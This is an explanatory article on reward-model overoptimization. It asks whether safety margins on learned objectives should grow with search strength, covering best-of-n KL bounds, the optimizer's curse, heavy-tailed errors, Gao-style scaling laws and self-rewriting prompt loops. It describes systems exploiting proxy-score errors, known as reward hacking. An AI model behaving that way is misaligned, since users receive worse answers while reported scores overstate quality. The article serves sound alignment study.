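# Should safety margins on a learned objective grow with the strength of the search applied to it?

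## What does it mean to search harder against a learned objective?

Many AI systems decide what to do in two stages. One component proposes options, such as draft answers or robot movements. Another scores each option, and the system acts on the one with the highest score. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a safe movement, the score usually comes from a model fitted to data, and it contains errors. Picking the highest score favors good options, but it also favors options whose scores are too high, and this second effect gets stronger as the system considers more options. Designers can leave a safety margin, meaning any allowance for error in the score. People disagree about whether that margin should grow with the search, partly because they mean different things by "margin" and "search".

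A language model can answer a question by writing several drafts and showing the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. Developers train the reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Suppose one draft in 10,000 has a feature, perhaps a certain layout, that earns it a very high score although the answer is wrong. With the same two models throughout, the user gets such an answer about once in 2,500 questions with 4 drafts, about once in 157 with 64 drafts, and nearly once in ten with 1,000 drafts.

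Real systems also fail in this way. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the winning draft's score kept rising with the number of drafts while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

The reward model in this example is a learned objective, meaning a score that is fitted to data and stands in for what people want. Other learned objectives include value functions, which estimate how well things will go from a given situation; trained verifiers, which check proposed solutions; and cost maps, which mark risky ground for a robot. An option's proxy score is the output of the learned objective, and its true value is how good it is by the standard that the objective approximates.

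For a mathematics problem, true value is whether the answer is right. It is less clear that an essay has a true value, since reward models mostly learn from comparisons and nobody observes a quality score directly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore judge a selection method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats an unselected one. This affects margins, because deducting half a point is meaningful only on a scale with fixed units.

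Search strength is how hard a system optimises the learned objective when the system is in use. The base policy is the distribution of options before any selection. For the language model, sampling from the base policy means writing a single response. Best-of-n means drawing n options from the base policy and returning the one with the highest proxy score, so n = 1 is the same as the base policy.

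### Measures of search strength

The easiest way to measure search is to count the candidates, but the count can mislead, because a thousand drafts that repeat the same two answers are far less search than a thousand different ones. Researchers therefore also measure how far selection moves the output from the base policy.

One such measure is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an option is after selection than before. Under best-of-n, the ratio can't exceed n, because an answer can be selected only if it appears among the n drafts. If the model writes an answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is at most n times p, and the chance that it is selected is no larger. Schweisthal and colleagues give the exact ratio as a sum of n terms, each at most 1, that depend only on where the answer's score ranks among the model's answers.

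When all answers are distinct and individually rare, the ratio for a given answer is n × u^(n − 1), where n is the number of drafts and u is the share of base-policy answers that score below it. With 64 drafts, an answer at the 99th percentile is about 34 times likelier than under the base policy. With 1,000 drafts, the same answer is about 23 times rarer than under the base policy, because a higher-scoring draft nearly always beats it. More search therefore concentrates selection in an ever thinner slice at the top of the ranking, where the reward model may have had few training examples.

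KL divergence condenses this shift into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected answers, in units called nats. For distinct answers the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) works out as log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n), since the winner's log u averages −1/n. That gives the standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. At 5.9 nats, the winning draft is typically about 370 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

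For years researchers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most raise the probability of the better output from 50% to 100%, so the true KL stays below log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to more general rewards and output spaces and gave conditions under which it holds with equality.

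Mroueh also derived bounds for other divergences, among them the chi-squared divergence, which is the average density ratio of the selected answers minus one. The measures grow at very different speeds:

| Drafts (n) | KL bound (nats) | Density ratio, at most | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 64 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1,000 | 499 |

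Increasing the number of drafts from 64 to 1,000 less than doubles the KL bound but multiplies the other two measures by about sixteen. Over this range, a margin proportional to KL would therefore grow much more slowly than one proportional to the density ratio, so anyone who says that a margin should "scale with search" needs to specify how they measure search.

Some systems have a second setting that controls search strength, besides the number of candidates, n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-n, which draws the final answer at random from the n candidates, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. A temperature parameter sets how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring candidates. At one extreme the method is ordinary best-of-n, and at the other it returns a random candidate, so a system can generate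 1,000 candidates and still search weakly.

Other systems search by repeated adjustment, and the natural measure for them is the number of optimiser iterations. Reinforcement learning, for example, changes the model itself step by step to raise its scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, with no penalty on KL, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimisers, because some of the change it measures can be irrelevant to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. KL is still useful for tracking a single optimiser.

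A search can also combine iteration and selection. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites and keeps the best if it scores higher than the current version. Twenty rounds produce 80 candidates, but this differs from best-of-80 because each round starts from the version kept after the previous one.

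For systems that plan, search also has a length, called the planning horizon, which is the number of future steps over which a planner predicts and sums rewards or costs. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and ten billion plans of ten steps. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, kept the horizon short and varied the number of candidates. Their simulated robot arm drew between 1 and 75 candidate movements, a verifier scored each over five predicted control steps, and the arm carried out the winner before choosing again. The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a trained model, which let them separate its mistakes from true outcomes. An episode of 200 steps contains 40 such choices, and each could select a movement that the verifier has overrated. Unlike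 a larger n, a longer horizon changes the objective as well as the search, since the score then depends on predictions further ahead.

### Where a margin can sit

The most direct kind of margin is a deduction from each option's score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) rank drafts by the proxy score minus λ times an estimate of its uncertainty, where λ is a penalty coefficient set by the designer. This is a lower confidence bound, and the general practice of scoring an uncertain option below its best estimate is called pessimism. They estimate uncertainty with a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If the network reproduces an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unusual. Suppose draft A scores 3.0 with uncertainty 1.5, and draft B scores 2.6 with uncertainty 0.2. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.5 and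 2.4, so B ranks higher.

A second option is to leave the individual scores alone and penalise the system for departing from the base policy. The usual version maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from that policy. As Beirami and colleagues explain, the solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores two points above another, its relative odds are multiplied by about 7.4 when β = 1 and by about 2.7 when β = 2. The coefficient β is therefore both a margin and a control on search strength. Sriraman and Block discuss an earlier method that uses the chi-squared divergence instead, which penalises the system more heavily for making an answer far more likely than it was under the base policy. Yu and colleagues object that such penalties treat all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They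 describe the design fairly, but a deduction from each answer's score avoids the problem only if its uncertainty estimate can distinguish reward-model errors from answers that are merely unfamiliar.

Limiting the search is cruder but often easiest. For best-of-n, this means setting a maximum n, which also bounds the KL divergence and the density ratio. Schweisthal and colleagues choose n from logged outcomes. They estimate how much each candidate n improves on a single draft, then take the n whose improvement has the highest lower confidence bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. A quantilizer instead limits the search by drawing at random from a top fraction of the base policy's options.

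The final place for a margin is a threshold below which the system takes a default action, such as asking a person, standing still or keeping what it already has. In Hu and Tang's loops, the default is to keep the current instructions unless a rewrite beats them. Khattar and colleagues analyse a rule that considers only movements with no predicted safety violation and selects no action if no movement qualifies.

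Deducting the same margin from every draft's score does not change which draft wins. If three drafts score 3.1, 2.7 and 1.9, deducting 1.0 from each leaves 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9, and the first still wins. The same is true if the deduction grows with n, as long as it is equal for every draft in the pool. As Sriraman and Block point out, no rescaling of the scores that preserves their order can affect best-of-n. To change which draft wins, a margin has to be larger for some drafts than for others. A uniform deduction matters only when the drafts are compared with an option outside the pool. If handing the question to a person is worth 2.5 on the same scale, the system sends its best draft before the deduction and calls the person after it. The deduction has the same effect as raising the threshold for sending a draft from 2.5 to 3.5.

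### When a margin grows by itself

The question is whether the setting of the margin must change when search strength rises and the learned objective stays fixed. The setting is the number that a designer chooses, such as λ, β, the maximum n or the height of the threshold. The learned objective has to stay fixed in this comparison because more training data might reduce its errors and justify a smaller margin even as the search expands.

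A significance test needs retuning as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a system keeps its default unless some candidate scores at least two standard errors above it, and every candidate is in fact exactly as good as the default. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single candidate passes by luck 2.3% of the time, and at least one of 64 candidates passes 77% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate at 2.3%, the designer must raise the threshold to about 3.4 standard errors for 64 candidates and about 4.1 for 1,000.

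Shrinkage, by contrast, deducts more from higher scores. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the proxy score equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true value given the score, or posterior mean, then lies a fixed fraction of the way from the average to the observed score. If true values and errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 2 points above average loses 1 point, and one that scores 4 above loses 2. Stronger search finds higher scores, so the winner's deduction grows even though the rule stays the same. Because the rule preserves the order of the options, it doesn't change which one wins and matters only when the winner is compared with a default.

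Hu and Tang derive the threshold for such a rule. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s² the variance of the true effects and e² the variance of the measurement errors. The system should accept the best candidate if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². If proposals do 2 points of harm on average, and the errors have four times the variance of the true effects, the threshold is 8 points. The threshold does not depend on the number of candidates. The significance test and this rule give opposite answers because the test controls how often a useless change gets through, while the rule maximises the expected gain from a single decision.

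The second result assumes that the errors are independent and that μ, s² and e² are known. When candidates share part of their error, for instance because the system compares them all with the same mismeasured default, the number of candidates enters Hu and Tang's formula for the posterior mean. Another kind of shared error arises when a reward model inflates the score of every long draft. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may well have the same bias, in which case the two will agree. A deduction based on their disagreement would then stay small however many drafts the system considered, even if the winning drafts became longer and worse.

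## How much does the winning score overstate the true value as the options multiply?

Even if a learned objective is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero for every option, the highest score in a pool will tend to be too high, because an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose by estimated value should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased.

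In the simplest case, all the options are worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is then too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that the average overstatement can't be negative, whatever the true values. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

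The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values spread apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made the overstatement look too small. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for options two standard deviations apart. At the wider spacing, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time, but its estimate is still too high on average.

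The best option can win and still have an inflated score. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate this overstatement from regret, the true value lost by not picking the best option. When three options are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85, but regret is zero because no choice could have been better. In their simulations of experiments with real differences between treatments, picking the highest uncorrected average kept regret lowest, although other methods often predicted the winner's performance better. A designer may therefore need a margin to forecast the winner's performance but not to choose the winner.

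### Normally distributed errors

Let the true values in the pool have standard deviation s, and let each score add an independent error with standard deviation e, both normally distributed around zero. The scores then have standard deviation √(s² + e²). Write m for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's expected score is

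m × √(s² + e²)

On average, an option's true value is the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its score, which is the shrinkage rule for normal errors. The winner's expected true value is therefore

m × s²/√(s² + e²)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the overstatement:

m × e²/√(s² + e²)

Arbuzov (2026) states an equivalent formula in *Decision System Engineering* and applies it both to best-of-n sampling and to choosing among trained models by their test scores. The following numbers use s = e = 1.

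| Options (n) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

For large n, m grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the overstatement grows slowly but without limit. It nearly doubles when the number of options goes from 16 to 1,000. As a share of the score it stays constant, at half in this example, so shrinkage, which deducts a fixed percentage, is right at every n. A deduction of a fixed number of points becomes too small as n grows.

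The winner's true value rises along with its score, even when errors dominate. With s = 1 and e = 3, going from 4 options to 1,000 raises the winner's true value from 0.33 to 1.02 and the overstatement from 2.9 to 9.2. Independent normal errors therefore can't by themselves explain overoptimization, in which the true value falls.

That conclusion assumes that the system has to pick something from the pool. If it can also keep a default, more options can do harm. Hu and Tang analyse the case in which every proposed change is equally harmful and the system adopts the best-scoring one whenever its score beats the default's. Suppose each change does 1 point of harm and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A single proposal looks like an improvement 16% of the time, the best of 4 does 50% of the time, and the best of 16 does 94% of the time. The expected loss per round therefore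 rises from 0.16 to 0.94 points, although every adopted change shows a measured gain.

The curse applies to decisions that vary continuously as well as to choices among separate options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives the same optimistic bias for decisions such as the weights in an investment portfolio tuned on past returns.

### Errors with heavy tails

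A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, strong selection gains almost nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a system that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of an accepted option returns to the average of the whole pool. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent and that the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail than the errors. The result is relevant to picking the best of n options because a high threshold has much the same effect as a large n.

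The reason is that the most likely way to reach a very high score depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. If s = 1 and the errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 10 most likely combines 5 points of true value with 5 of error. This even split is about 70 billion times likelier than an average option with an error of 10, because each additional point from a single source lowers the likelihood by more than the last. If the density of large errors instead falls only with the cube of their size, an error of 10 is just eight times rarer than an error of 5. An average option with an error of 10 is then about 34,000 times likelier than the even split, so a score of 10 mostly indicates a huge error rather than a high true value.

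The expected true value equals the pool average with no selection, rises above it as selection strengthens, and then falls back to it under extreme selection. Independence keeps it from dropping below the average. Beyond the peak, a percentage deduction no longer fits, because a higher score means a lower expected true value, and a sensible rule would prefer a moderately high score to the highest one.

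Conversely, Kwa and colleagues proved that the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises if true values have no upper limit, the errors are independent of true value, and the errors' tails fall off fast enough, as those of a normal distribution do.

The evidence on whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors is indirect. Errors are hard to observe, so Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring strings reached 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. These results suggest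 light tails over the range that a system drawing a few thousand candidates would explore. They can't rule out a flaw that appears in one response in a million, which a stronger search could find.

### Errors that depend on the option

Researchers have seen true quality fall under selection by reward models, so if the tails are light, something else in the normal model must be wrong. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is probably what fails. A learned objective should make larger errors on options unlike its training data, and those options then get a disproportionate share of the highest scores. Arbuzov lists a familiar, related effect: small units, such as small schools, fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking because their averages are the noisiest.

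Suppose that, on average, nine options in ten are ordinary, with accurate scores and normally distributed true values (standard deviation 1). The rest are unusual. Each is worth exactly 0, but its score has a normally distributed, unbiased error with a standard deviation of 3. With 10 options, an ordinary one wins about 73% of the time, and the winner is worth about 1.1 on average. With 1,000 options, about 100 are unusual, and the best score among them is about 7.5, compared with about 3.2 among the ordinary ones. An unusual option, worth 0, therefore wins almost every time. If the unusual options were worth −1 instead, picking the top scorer from 1,000 options would do worse on average than picking at random.

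A larger margin for unusual options would fix the problem in this example, if the system can recognise such options. A deduction based only on the score or on n would not, because it would be the same for an ordinary option and an unusual one with equal scores.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that recognising strange options is not always enough. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one unit of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. The score is unbiased at every level of true value. Yet options that score at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, and those that score at least 3 average only about 0.34, because most high scorers are ordinary options with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches zero as the score rises. With these numbers it approaches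 1, because the better ordinary options need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. In either case, further selection eventually stops helping.

### Errors in common

Errors common to all the options have the opposite effect from errors common to all the judges. An error that shifts every option's score by the same amount can't change the winner, and it weakens the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high half the time, and the average overstatement disappears. In the normal model, only the part of the error that differs between options enters the formula. With s = e = 1 and half of the error variance common to all options, the overstatement at n = 1,000 falls from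 2.29 to 1.32. The common part still makes any single forecast unreliable, though it averages out over many decisions if its mean is zero.

Errors that several judges share about the same option are more troublesome, because averaging doesn't remove them. Averaging k judges whose errors have correlation ρ leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the error variance. Arbuzov's example is a panel of twelve with a correlation of 0.9, which removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. In the normal model with 1,000 options, this panel would cut the overstatement only from 2.29 to 2.13, while twelve independent judges would cut it to about 0.26.

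### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the normal model on their loops, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The loop scored every rewrite on the same small set of selection items, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 items never used for selection. Most of their comparisons vary the number of selection items rather than the number of candidates, n, so they mainly test how the overstatement depends on the size of the error, e.

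The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of the loops' rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. To test the normal model's prediction for a single choice, Hu and Tang split the 600 items, picked each round's best rewrite on one part and measured it on the other. With 16 items for selection, the winner's true advantage over the round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034, because a few catastrophic rewrites give that distribution heavier tails than a normal one.

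They then compared the model, whose assumptions about typical effects came from a separate pilot, with complete loops that selected on small sets. For changes adopted in the first round, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points of accuracy with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The model predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. These predictions were close on average but missed by several points on some individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the measured gain was 12.9 points too high, while the model predicted 7.0.

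Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses of their main study in advance, then ran each loop for 20 rounds with eight random seeds per condition. After the last round, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high when it was based on 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it was based on 256.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 items | Excess of final score, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess of final score, 256 items |
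|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Better measurement made the reported gains more accurate on every task, although the difference on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. It clearly improved the instructions only on TREC. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items had a reported gain of 12.5 points, but their actual performance ended slightly below where it started.

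Hu and Tang also applied GEPA, a published tool that evolves instructions by having a language model reflect on failures. This time the amount of search varied. On TREC with 16 items, runs with a budget of 1,000 evaluations had a reported gain of 38.8 points and a true gain of 19.2. A second set of runs, with 2,250 evaluations, had a reported gain of 45.0 and a true gain of 18.5. The two sets used different servers, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with extra search mostly increasing the overstatement rather than the true gain.

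A stricter rule for accepting changes worked in isolated decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, a threshold calibrated on the pilot beat greedy acceptance, which takes any measured improvement, by 0.77 points per decision. Over whole runs, however, none of the tested rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. The calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points behind it on average, and a rule that chose on half of the items and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points behind, though chance could explain either difference. A conventional significance test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7 and 12 points on the two TREC settings.

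One possible explanation is that reusing the items creates an unintended margin. The current instructions won partly by luck on those same 16 items, so any replacement has to beat an inflated score. The inflation tends to grow as the luck accumulates, and it rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. Consistent with this, changes adopted against an earlier winner overstated their gains by 5.2 points, about half of what the model predicts for fresh items. In one trial with 64 items and only three seeds per condition, drawing a new selection set every round doubled the number of adopted changes and lowered the final true gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

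The reliable fix that needed the fewest evaluations corrected the reported gain and left the selection unchanged. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search budget with 16 items. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so a single check of this size often can't show whether a particular loop has improved the instructions.

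## What happens to true quality when best-of-n sampling is pushed further?

Hu and Tang could measure true accuracy because their questions had known answers. For open-ended requests, measuring quality across thousands of drafts would take far more human judgements than researchers can usually collect. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of people, a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the true value. They used it to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

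The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R is the gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α is how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends downward. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty.) They chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

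### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). At the peak, the KL divergence is d² = α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

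Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration. The best-of-n curve then gives these gains:

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Drawing seven times the optimal number of drafts loses 5% of the gain, and stopping at 16 drafts loses 10%. With these numbers, a designer who sets a maximum n only needs to get the order of magnitude right.

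Independent normal errors alone would not make the true value fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. They think ordinary selection for noise instead makes α lower than the slope of the proxy score.

### Better proxies and KL penalties

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one reduced the benefit of optimisation but left the peak at almost the same divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the useful amount of search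 depends more on the reward model than on the model that writes the answers.

Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, and increased the amount by which the proxy score exceeded the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

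If the finding holds generally, a KL penalty limits how far the search goes but does not improve the true quality reached at a given divergence. As long as the penalty is strong enough for training to settle, a designer would have no reason to increase the coefficient just because more training steps are available. The right coefficient would depend on the proxy, because a better proxy supports greater divergence.

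Later experiments also show that a penalty can be too strong or too weak. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models on the verdicts of language-model judges. The weakest of their five penalties gave the highest gold rating, possibly because even that run moved only about one nat from its starting point. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak in an exploratory run with a weak penalty, compared with at most 0.007 under two stronger penalties.

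A penalty whose reference model is periodically reset may do more than stop the search early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in rounds, with each round's penalty measured from a newly reset reference model. This gave better results than a fixed penalty measured from the original model. Keeping the original reference but weakening the penalty each round also improved notably on the fixed penalty, though less than resetting the reference did. Gao's comparison with early stopping therefore may not apply when the reference model changes.

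Another option is to collect new preference labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning formula to the case where developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The gain would increase by βd log k, and the peak would move k times further out. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, which cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

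The rise and fall also appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied three such methods to models that summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about as well.

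### How much search the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one for the largest achievable gain by reducing the problem to a choice among random numbers.

In their model, every possible answer has a true value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Developers have M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and they picked the pairs without knowing the true values or the prompt. The base policy chooses a suitable answer without regard to value, so its expected value is μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the base policy may be at most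 K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain over μ is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the ceiling. The proof handles them separately.

The limit from K starts with a standard inequality about changing a distribution. For any quantity f, the average of f under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen answer's value exceeds μ, where t is any positive number. Under the base policy that excess is an ordinary normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing the inequality by t gives

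gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M starts with a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, defined as the excess of the best suitable answer among those compared, or zero if none is above average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are suitable. Because Z is either zero or the excess of one of these answers, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × excess) over all of them. Averaging over the normal draws gives at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). The average of tZ is no larger than the logarithm of the average of exp(tZ), so

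gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset gets close to this ceiling. Developers can take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large K and M, choosing well from this ranking gains about σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The ceiling is then at most about √2 times this gain, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. The same holds with noisy labels if developers rank answers by the share of comparisons each one wins.

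In this model, the useful divergence budget grows with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons and does not depend on the available computation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by at most 2.3 nats. If p is 1%, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the budget from 2.6 to 8.7 nats and the ceiling on the gain from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

This logarithmic limit is less strict than it sounds for best-of-n, because KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of n. Ten times the data supports up to about ten times as many drafts, or about three times as many if the useful budget follows the all-pairs design. The maximum n should therefore rise as developers collect more comparisons, but it can stay the same when computation gets cheaper.

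The theorem limits how much true value can rise, but it does not imply that true value will fall. In the all-pairs design, the proxy score is the posterior mean of true value given the comparisons, so searching harder against it cannot lower the expected true value, although beyond some point it adds nothing. Expected true value can fall only if the proxy score is incorrectly inferred from the data.

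The model also leaves out generalisation, which is most of what makes reward models useful. It treats true values as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model learns features that carry over to answers it has never seen. The single number p has to represent all of this. The case for applying the formula to real systems therefore depends on experiments.

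Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label answers from a 4-billion-parameter language model, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score across values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

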